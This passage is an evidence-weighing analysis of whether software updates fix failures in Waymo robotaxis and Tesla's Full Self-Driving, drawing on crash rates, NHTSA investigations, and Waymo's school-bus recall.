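These totals include every kind of failure that led to a reported crash, however rare. The heavy-tail argument is about how hard it is to improve a car further, so it can be right even about a car that is already much safer than a human driver. The totals do put an upper limit on how much injury per mile rare failures can have caused so far. But they are weak evidence about disasters rarer than one in several hundred million miles, and Waymo says it has too few miles to assess deaths separately.

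Waymo's results in newer cities are some evidence that its system generalises. The injury crash rate was 0.52 per million miles in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix, where Waymo has operated for much longer. A system that had only memorised corrections for Phoenix would not do this well elsewhere. But Waymo may have trained on local data before opening in the newer cities, and most of the driving there is presumably routine.

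A low crash rate doesn't show that fixes lowered it. The cars might have been this safe from the start because they have many sensors and don't get drunk or tired. A drop in the rate from one software version to the next would be better evidence, but Waymo pools the crash data from all its releases.

Independent figures by year partly fill the gap. Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The driverless rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate hardly changed. However, the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so the size of the change is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from a 62% fall to a 19% rise.

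More recent progress is also uncertain. Waymo reported 0.71 injury crashes and 0.28 airbag crashes per million miles through December 2025. For the miles added in the June 2026 totals, which include miles in Atlanta, the rates were about 0.6 and 0.3, calculated by subtracting the December totals from the June ones. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The total crash rate is also an imprecise measure of the car's own failures, because other drivers cause most of the crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hit the Waymo. Removing every failure in the car's own driving could therefore lower the total by only about a sixth, unless the car also got better at avoiding crashes that other drivers cause.

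Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure how safely the cars drive on freeways. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the state's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways in 2026, although their overall crash rate per mile was falling.

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate even a crash rate for other companies' driverless cars.

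### Falling rates and rising counts

The number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the distance driven, so it can rise while the cars get safer. Between 2023 and 2024, the crash rate that Teoh and colleagues measured fell by a third, but driverless mileage more than quadrupled, and the number of crashes rose from 16 to 47. If a fleet doubles its mileage every year, its crash rate has to halve every year to keep the number of crashes the same.

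Los Angeles County had 69 reported Waymo crashes in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 through early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But the newspaper calculated that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Most of these crashes were minor, and just over 80% of the county's 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury.

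The fall from 57 to six probably exaggerates the improvement. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, and Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the reported crashes they examined were too minor for most people to report to the police. The federal regulator then raised the property damage threshold for reporting, so some of these crashes may still be happening but no longer have to be reported.

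The number of failures matters in its own right because people who share the road with a growing fleet experience the total harm. It also helps distinguish a heavy tail from a short list of problems. Waymo's fleet now drives roughly 200 million miles a year. With Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise, a fleet of that size would meet about 200 surprises a year, nearly all of them new, and a fleet ten times larger would meet about 2,000. If there were only 100 kinds and each was fixed perfectly and immediately, no fleet would ever have more than 100 surprises in total. A steady rate of new kinds of failure per mile, long after the common ones are gone, is therefore a sign of a heavy tail, although news stories about such failures would also increase simply because the fleet had grown.

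### Edge cases and remote assistance

Koopman now thinks the industry will probably not solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) defines an edge case as anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, so an edge case need not be rare on the road. For example, heavy winter coats are an edge case for a car trained only in summer, and that gap may be easy to fill.

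Unusual combinations of ordinary things are harder. When a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car can drive on once the way is clear. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. A hundred ordinary features can form 161,700 combinations of three, and although most of these don't change what the car should do, engineers can't collect examples of them all.

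Koopman adds that retraining on an edge case may not fix even that case. He suspects end-to-end learning makes it harder to find the data that will correct a bad behavior, though he calls this speculation. He asks developers to catch enough edge cases that people can accept the remaining risk, not to catch all of them. He thinks reaching that point is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

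Until then, he argues, robotaxis need remote assistants, people at a distance who help when the car is unsure. In terms of the formula, an assistant can prevent failures of kinds that nobody has seen. If the car recognises a fraction $d$ of new situations in time and the assistant resolves a fraction $r$ of those, the rate of such failures falls to

$$(1-dr)\,R(t).$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $r = 0.95$, the system with 100,000 kinds of failure would go about 7 million miles between surprises, far more than it gained from a billion miles of individual fixes. With $d = 0.5$, it would go about 1.9 million miles.

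A high $d$ is hard to achieve because learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they haven't trained on. The assistant also has to understand the scene, which may require reviewing what happened before the call, and have enough time and control over the car to act. Even then, the assistant can make a mistake that the car can't detect. In January 2026, an assistant's mistake led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. Koopman also warns that after a power cut or an earthquake, many cars could need help at once, with too few assistants to help them.

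Waymo says remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and is one reason it could expand safely. Its crash rates therefore measure the cars and their remote assistants together, so a fall in those rates could come from better assistance as well as better driving by the network.

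## Tesla's Full Self-Driving: updates and repeated failures

A Tesla running FSD (Supervised) has no remote assistant to call. When the car can't handle a situation, the driver has to notice in time and take over. Tesla can use that takeover as a record of the failure, so its customers find faults as well as prevent crashes.

Tesla moved FSD to an end-to-end network in 2024 with version 12. Version 14 arrived in October 2025, and version 15 began reaching a first group of US customers on November 21, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). The current release is v15.0.1, and Tesla plans to release version 15 widely in December. Cars with an older computer run a reduced "v14.3 Lite", so several versions are on the road at once.

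### From a takeover to a new release

After taking over, drivers can choose a reason for the intervention on the car's screen, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7*. Tesla also collects rare and difficult cases from the fleet. In the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, it attributes better handling of unusual objects in the car's path to "sourcing infrequent events from the fleet", and better handling of complicated traffic lights to reinforcement learning on hard examples. To improve handling of small animals, Tesla also used harder examples and added rewards for what it calls proactive safety. Engineers can replay an old incident with the new network, as Elluswamy did with the pedestrian walking a dog. Tesla then sends the new version to a few customers before the rest.

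The notes don't give the number of clips or the test results. Version 14.3, released in April 2026, also had a rewritten AI compiler and runtime, which Tesla says made reactions 20% faster (Tesla North, *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update*, 2026). A car might therefore stop better at a red light because it reacts faster, even if it has learned nothing new about traffic lights.

Tesla's handling of yellow lights shows how its way of fixing faults has changed. In a 2023 recall, before the end-to-end network, Tesla rewrote the rule for stopping at them. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes a trade-off between the braking needed to stop, the time needed to enter and leave the intersection, and the distance the car would cover before the light turned red. Engineers could read and test that rule. In 2026, Tesla again listed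 yellow lights among the improvements for v14.3, but this time it corrected the behaviour with training examples. This is weak evidence that the fault recurred, because Tesla had replaced the driving software in between and the new network may never have learned what the old rule contained.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

By August 2024, owners were reporting that FSD ran red lights, according to OECD's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving System Fails to Stop at Red Lights* (2024). NHTSA opened a formal investigation, PE25012, on October 7, 2025. The opening summary, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and 23 injuries.

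In six crashes that Tesla had reported, the car entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars had stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red, the opposite of the simulated cars' failure to restart. Some complaints instead alleged that the car did not detect the light's colour correctly. Both failures break the same rule, but engineers would probably need different clips to correct each one.

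Another 22 reports, some of which may overlap with the others, describe cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines, or tried to turn onto a road despite wrong-way signs.

By December 3, 2025, the total had reached 80, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Of the 22 additional reports, 18 were complaints, which owners may have filed because the investigation was in the news. Tesla's count of active FSD purchases and subscriptions also grew, from 1.04 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.74 million a year later, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). If the failure rate per user stayed the same, that growth would produce about two thirds more incidents.

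The training on traffic lights in v14.3 came four months after NHTSA's count of 80, so those reports can't show whether it worked. NHTSA's public summaries don't give the FSD version for each incident, so it is also unclear whether any of the 2025 failures persisted after an earlier fix. The fix for opposing-lane failures is itself hard to identify, because the version 15 notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better detection of road signs, which could help with wrong-way signs, but no change aimed at lane choice.

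NHTSA asked Tesla for the software version, location and detailed timeline of each incident, and for every related change to FSD. Tesla replied that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It expected to answer the detailed questions for only about ten incidents a week. NHTSA moved the deadline from January to February 23, and then to March 9, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* (2026).

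### Fixes for particular places

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but the agency doesn't explain in its summary what Tesla did.

Tesla may have fixed the failure at Joppa by correcting its map. In its December letter, NHTSA asks for the map version at each incident location and how FSD resolves conflicts between the map and the cameras. A map correction would leave the network unchanged, so the car could make the same mistake at other intersections with a similar layout. If Tesla instead retrained the network on clips from Joppa, the correction might carry over to other places, or the network might only learn to recognise Joppa. Tests at similar intersections left out of the training data would show whether the correction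 carried over.

In 2024, Business Insider reported, citing current and former employees, that Tesla prioritized data from routes driven by Elon Musk and prominent users. If so, FSD may have improved more on those streets than elsewhere. Prakash and colleagues saw a similar gap in simulation between the training conditions and new weather.

Prominent users post many of the videos people use to judge a new version, so if giving priority to their routes produced a fix that worked mainly there, the fix would look more general than it was. However, the account doesn't establish what share of the training data came from those routes, or whether failures elsewhere went uncorrected because of that priority.

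### Glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the camera view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this system on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

NHTSA's investigation now covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the investigation's first stage, describes cars that didn't detect the poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

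The driving network misses a vehicle, and the detection system fails to register that the network's visibility is poor. Fixing the detection system would only give the driver a better chance to compensate for the network's failure.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. At least six would presumably have happened anyway, even though the original incidents are usually the easiest test of a fix.

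In April 2025, Tesla announced another remedy, "direct photon counting", which it said eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. Its effect in fog or dust is less clear.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. In its opening summary for that stage (2026), NHTSA expressed concern about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", but it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports failures both before and after software updates, but neither of NHTSA's summaries identifies a crash in a car with the new detection system. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that might include such a crash. Until it knows which software those cars had, it can't tell whether the failures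 recurred after the update or the crashes involved cars that never received it.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed to judge the fix. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names two detectors, the older Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, NHTSA asked how many training, validation and test examples contained fog, glare or airborne dust, and how often the detector was right, raised a false alarm or missed poor visibility. NHTSA also asked how much Tesla expected each change to reduce crashes and how much it actually did.

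If Tesla raises the detector's threshold, drivers get fewer false warnings about harmless glare, but the system misses more dangerous cases. Too many false warnings may teach drivers to ignore them. In its letter, NHTSA asked whether Tesla's efforts since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility had led to more missed detections. That would be displacement, but the letter doesn't establish whether it happened.

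The letter also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert could cancel some of the benefit of better detection. More recently, the notes in *Version 2026.14.6.6* describe a change that lets FSD keep control during "temporary system degradations" and recover without the driver. These degradations may be computer faults, but if they include poor camera views, FSD will keep driving in some of the situations where NHTSA wants it to alert the driver in time.

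### Railway crossings

Failures at railway crossings predate version 12. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that NBC News interviewed six drivers who had experienced them and found seven other videos, the earliest from June 2023. NHTSA told NBC in September 2025 that it had raised the issue with Tesla, and in October it included crossings in PE25012.

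Baio (2025) describes complaints that cars ignored railroad crossings or stopped on the tracks. These failures may have different causes. A car that ignores a crossing may not recognise the signals, while one that stops on the tracks may have recognised the crossing but misjudged where to wait. In one video from NBC, the crossing arms were less than halfway down, and Carscoops suggests that this may help explain why the car didn't stop, though later incidents are harder to explain this way.

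Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026) reports the account of Joshua Brown, a Texas driver whose car stopped at a lowered railroad gate with the train in sight, then drove through the gate by itself. Brown accelerated to get clear, and the train passed less than two seconds later. Lambert's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) describes a near miss that August, after Tesla had released seven smaller updates to v14.3.

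| Date | FSD version | Incident or change |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Unknown | A car drives onto tracks in Pennsylvania, and a train hits it after the occupants have got out |
| March 8, 2026 | Unknown | A car drives through lowered barriers near West Covina, California, at 23 mph |
| March 19, 2026 | v14.1.4 | Release notes list better handling of "static and dynamic gates" |
| April 2026 | Before the v14.3 rollout | Brown's car sets off through a lowered arm |
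| The next day | v14.3 | Tesla begins releasing a version with better handling of objects "extending, hanging, or leaning" into the car's path |
| August 2026 | v14.3.7 | A car slows for flashing lights and a train, then tries to cross until the driver brakes |

The two changes in the table may not have been fixes for railway crossings. The line about gates in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5* (2026) could refer to car park gates. Some observers took the v14.3 wording to mean crossing arms, but Tesla doesn't mention railways there. Earlier incidents could have prompted the v14.3 change, but Brown's is very unlikely to have done so, since Tesla could not have collected clips, retrained the network and tested it in one day.

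If v14.3 was meant to make cars stop for crossing arms, the August incident may be a recurrence. The driver, the journalist Lei Xing, described flashing lights and a loud horn but did not mention an arm. A network trained to avoid an arm across its path might still fail to stop for flashing lights. If Tesla never trained v14.3 on active crossings, however, the incident is the old failure, which had not been fixed. Either way, the incident shows that the failure was still possible on v14.3.7.

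The failure has persisted since 2023, which suggests that replacing most of the hand-written driving software with a network did not solve it. This doesn't show that the failure rate stayed the same, because cars may now stop correctly at far more crossings, and drivers have little reason to post videos of correct stops.

### The school-zone petition

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition. The review covers an estimated 1,000 cars and lists no crashes.

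The petition doesn't concern customers' cars, but Tesla wrote in its notes for v14.3 that it had unified the model used in FSD and Robotaxi, so a fault in one could affect the other. Six weeks after the review opened, Tesla listed improved speed handling in school zones among the changes in version 15. Tesla described the new behaviour as "more natural", which doesn't necessarily mean the car keeps to the posted limit.

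### Tesla's safety figures

In October 2026, Tesla reported one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD in North America over 12 months. It estimated one per 660,164 miles for the average US driver, and bases its claim that FSD is nine times safer than a human on that comparison. Teslas driven manually with active safety features had one per 2,031,221 miles. FSD went about three times as far between major collisions as those cars, which are at least the same make and have similar safety equipment.

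Nobody outside Tesla has audited these figures. Electrek objects that Tesla doesn't break them down by type of incident or share the data with outside researchers. Tesla was then advertising that the system was seven times safer than a human driver. That ratio covers all driving, so it could be accurate even if the system can't reliably detect a crossing barrier, though Electrek argues otherwise. For the same reason, the ratio is weak evidence that the fault is gone.

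The supervising driver's corrections also lower the collision count. Lei Xing's near miss isn't in it because he braked. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver took control six seconds before a crash, too late to avoid it, the crash would count under the federal rules but not in Tesla's figures.

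Tesla reports more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests for Europe without a collision due to FSD's performance. At the average US rate, human drivers would have about 1.2 major collisions over that distance, and would have none about 30% of the time. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. These tests can catch regressions at traffic lights and roundabouts on those routes, but they provide little evidence about whether a correction works on other streets.

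Tesla announced "25x better handling of safety critical cases" for version 15, and in the release notes it attributes a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions to a new vision encoder. Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or given the figures behind the comparison. Phil Duan, who helps lead the company's self-driving work, wrote that version 15 was 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet, and that the difference appears only over millions of miles. The estimate presumably comes from internal driving or simulation, since Tesla was only starting to send version 15 to customers.

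If major collisions fell by the same factor, FSD would have one about every 150 million miles. Tesla would need about 450 million miles without a major collision to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. It would need only about 18 million such miles to show an improvement over the earlier figure, provided the roads and drivers were similar.

### Missing data for each version

Outsiders need the miles driven on each version to calculate how an update changed a failure rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for FSD mileage by month, but it didn't ask for mileage by software version in either of its two long requests. Several versions run at the same time, so monthly totals alone wouldn't give a failure rate for each. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this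 may have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) also opened an audit of late crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed.

Tesla withholds from the public much of what it reports to regulators. It redacted three fields in its report on a fatal crash in New Jersey in July 2025, in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that the report confirms driver assistance was active, but the published record doesn't show whether it was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same uncertainty about three other deaths. Land Line reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

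Driver interventions would be more informative than crashes because they are more common and include failures that the driver caught in time. Tesla collects them and asks drivers for the reason, but it doesn't publish rates by version and type of failure. Those rates could also fall even if the network hadn't improved. The car now displays the distance driven without an intervention, and the app shows the owner's longest streak, so some drivers may wait longer before taking over.

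Tesla's internal tests could answer more of these questions. In its July letter, NHTSA notes that Tesla's documents on the degradation detection system often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. The agency asks how Tesla defines the term, whether the definition has changed, and how successive versions compare.

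## Waymo and stopped school buses

For most of Tesla's repeated failures, outsiders don't know which software version the car was running or what went wrong inside it. Waymo, however, told NHTSA in a December 2025 recall filing (25E084) which software release had made its robotaxis drive past stopped school buses, how this had happened and when engineers had corrected it. Its cars still passed stopped buses after the correction. The case is only indirect evidence about end-to-end policies, because Waymo combines a trained model with a separate checking layer and didn't specify in the filing which part its engineers had changed.

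In Texas, where most of the publicly known cases occurred, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out and its lights flashing. They can't proceed until the bus moves off, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

### How the August release made cars pull away

Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In the release of August 20, 2025, engineers changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

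This is a regression, because by Waymo's account the behaviour appeared only with the August release. It resembles the interference that retraining can cause, except that it came from the interaction between two parts of a system. The feature had done no harm with the old predictions, and the new predictions may well have been more accurate on average. Engineers who tested either part alone could have missed the problem. They would have needed closed-loop tests in which a car waits beside a stopped bus long enough to pull away. Nothing indicates that the regression was also displacement, since Waymo didn't describe the new prediction method as a fix for an earlier failure.

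The release reached most cars in mid-September. On September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. In October, engineers investigating why such passes had become more frequent found the cause, and on October 30 a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule.

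Waymo's cars received this hotfix between November 5 and November 17. It prioritised staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over making way for another vehicle. Waymo linked 12 citations to the original behaviour, all from September 25 to November 14, and reported no collisions. Waymo did not describe the hotfix's other changes to driving around school buses, so a later improvement could not be credited to the new priority alone.

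The recall came after the November hotfix and included no new software. In a November 24 email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo decided on the recall on December 2 and filed it on December 10, listing the November hotfix as the remedy. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, counts the November update and the December recall as two failed attempts, but both involved the same update and should count as one.

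### Passes that the release doesn't explain

Atlanta's public schools reported six passes between May and November 11, 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* The newspaper doesn't date them all, but a count starting in May implies at least one pass about three months before the August release. Waymo's reference to an "increased" rate also suggests that some passes occurred before it.

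The Austin school district's bus cameras recorded Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses 19 times from August 19, when term started, to November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The first passes were in the first week of school, when few cars could have had the new release.

Together, the two districts had recorded 25 passes by November 14, and Waymo linked 12 citations to the release. Some of the other 13 passes may have had the same cause, for instance if Waymo didn't count Atlanta's notices as citations. But even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of that city's 19 passes still have no public explanation.

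NewsNation describes videos in which some cars stopped briefly and then drove round the bus, which fits Waymo's account. Other cars passed the first stop arm, halted abruptly alongside the bus and then passed the second arm, and some did not stop at all. Koopman argues that the recall explanation doesn't match many of the videos, because the cars never visibly slowed. He adds that the cars that stopped and started again were generally not moving out of a bus's way.

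His point about cars that never slowed is the stronger of the two. Waymo's explanation covers cars that were "stopped or stopping", so it can't explain a car that drove straight past. His other point is weaker because the software wrongly classified cars as blocking a vehicle, so a car could have pulled away for that reason even when it was blocking nothing.

The Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation is hard to classify. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car coming out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus on September 22, the same day as Waymo's first known case. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, past students who were getting off, and down the other side. Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from there. If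 so, the car may have failed to detect the signals, in which case a rule about which priority comes first would not have helped.

Koopman suspects that end-to-end systems are harder to correct and speculates that switching to one caused Waymo's school bus problem. The filing gives this idea little support, since a new prediction method could also conflict with an older feature in a modular system. But the idea remains possible, because the trained model could have caused the passes that Waymo's explanation doesn't cover.

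### Passes after the hotfix

On November 5, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that it had updated its software to improve driving around school buses. The district's lawyers replied on November 20 that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses five more times since that letter and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Their reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

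These five passes are weak evidence against the hotfix. The last was on November 14, three days before the update had reached every car, so those cars may still have been running the old software. A pass on December 1, after the update had reached every car, is much stronger evidence. Austin's school police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. That would have given the car ample time to respond to the lights.

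In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two Waymo cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" after the tests (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions".

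The session was part of a targeted data fix if Waymo trained its model on those recordings, but it isn't known whether Waymo did, or when cars first ran a version trained on them. In October and November, Waymo had needed several weeks to find the cause of the original problem and update every car. So the passes soon after the session show that the problem remained, but not that training on the new data failed to fix it. The recordings would also have included a variety of lights and stop arms but few of the conditions on a busy street, because the buses were in a parking lot.

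Waymo used the session to record light patterns, which suggests that poor recognition of the signals was part of the problem. It would have had little reason to record them if the only problem had been cars pulling away to unblock a bus. A pass on December 19 also fits this explanation. A Waymo appeared to slow but did not come to a complete stop as an adult and a child crossed the road to a bus, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

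By mid-January, Austin's total had risen to 24, including five passes after the remedy date. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates four of them to December and one to January 12. Another followed on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later added a pass on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. That makes at least seven in Austin after the hotfix.

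### The wrong answer from a remote assistant

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January 12 pass, the only one after the hotfix with a detailed public account. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

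The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by while it waited. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind.

This incident had a different cause from the one in the recall. The car had stopped, as the law requires, and moved only after a person gave it wrong information. Better training for assistants or a clearer video feed might prevent a repeat without changing the driving software.

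The software still contributed to the failure. It had not determined on its own whether the signals were active, although the lights were flashing in daylight. Waymo told Congress in February 2026 that its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), but on January 12 the car accepted the assistant's answer. A model that recognised active signals more reliably would not have needed the assistant's help, or could have rejected the answer.

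NHTSA had already raised the possibility of such errors on December 3. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the system or an assistant could use to decide that a car may proceed.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates NTSB's preliminary account. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause of this pass or the others in Austin.

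### Sorting the incidents

| Incidents | Most likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, before August 20, 2025 | Different cause | The release did not yet exist |
| Austin, late August to mid-September | Unknown | Few cars can have had the release |
| 12 citations, September 25 to November 14 | Original cause | Waymo traced them to the release |
| Other passes up to November 14 | Unknown | Waymo has not publicly explained them |
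| Austin, four passes in December, one on January 14 and one on March 25 | Recurrence, cause unknown | Cars broke the same rule after the hotfix |
| Austin, January 12, 2026 | Different cause | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer |

The label "recurrence" in the table depends on how broadly the failure mode is defined. If it means driving past a bus whose signals are active, the failure returned after the hotfix, and the January 12 pass is another instance. No recurrence has been confirmed under the narrower definition, which is pulling away because the system treats the car as blocking a priority vehicle. The hotfix may have completely removed the fault that Waymo's engineers found and left another fault with the same result.

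The broader definition is right for judging whether the cars became safe around school buses, since a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever caused the car to pass, but the narrower one is a better test of whether engineers can remove a regression they have traced. The public record is consistent with engineers having removed this one, but it contains too little about the later passes to confirm it.

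Waymo's filing may also have encouraged people to expect too much from the fix. The behaviour described in the recall was one way of passing a bus. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that a software issue "contributed to" the incidents, which leaves room for other causes. But in the same statement, he said that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers "in this important area", a phrase that covers school buses in general.

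### NHTSA's recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA uses recall queries to review whether an earlier recall solved the problem, and opening one does not mean it has found that the recall failed. NHTSA wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

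Public figures for Austin suggest that the hotfix made a difference. The school district recorded about 1.5 passes a week before the hotfix was complete. There were seven known passes between then and March 25, or about 0.4 a week (0.5 if roughly four weeks of school holidays are left out). Unless many more went unreported, the rate fell by about two thirds, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

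NHTSA must be counting differently. If it included all 25 passes that Austin and Atlanta recorded by mid-November 2025, at least 26 later incidents would be needed for a majority to fall after the remedy date, and the seven in Austin would be a small part of them. But *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a second-hand account of the opening document, reports that NHTSA listed only eight citations from Austin and kept the total confidential. If NHTSA left out many of the earlier passes, far fewer later ones would make a majority.

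The second period is also much longer than the first. About two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the hotfix rollout, and almost a year between then and the query. Even a much improved fleet could have more incidents in the longer period.

### The missing number of bus encounters

To compare the two periods fairly, NHTSA needs to know how many times Waymo cars encountered a stopped school bus in each. The table uses invented numbers to show why.

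| Hypothetical period | Passes | Encounters with stopped buses | Passes per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hotfix | 30 | 10,000 | 3 |
| After, if encounters grew with time and fleet size | 40 | 80,000 | 0.5 |
| After, if cars mostly avoided school buses | 40 | 10,000 | 4 |

In both of the later cases, most passes came after the fix, but the chance of a pass fell by five sixths in the first and rose by a third in the second. Without knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth.

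In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was involved in each reported incident. It didn't ask Waymo to divide the encounters by version, so a single total for each vehicle would not be enough to calculate failure rates before and after the hotfix.

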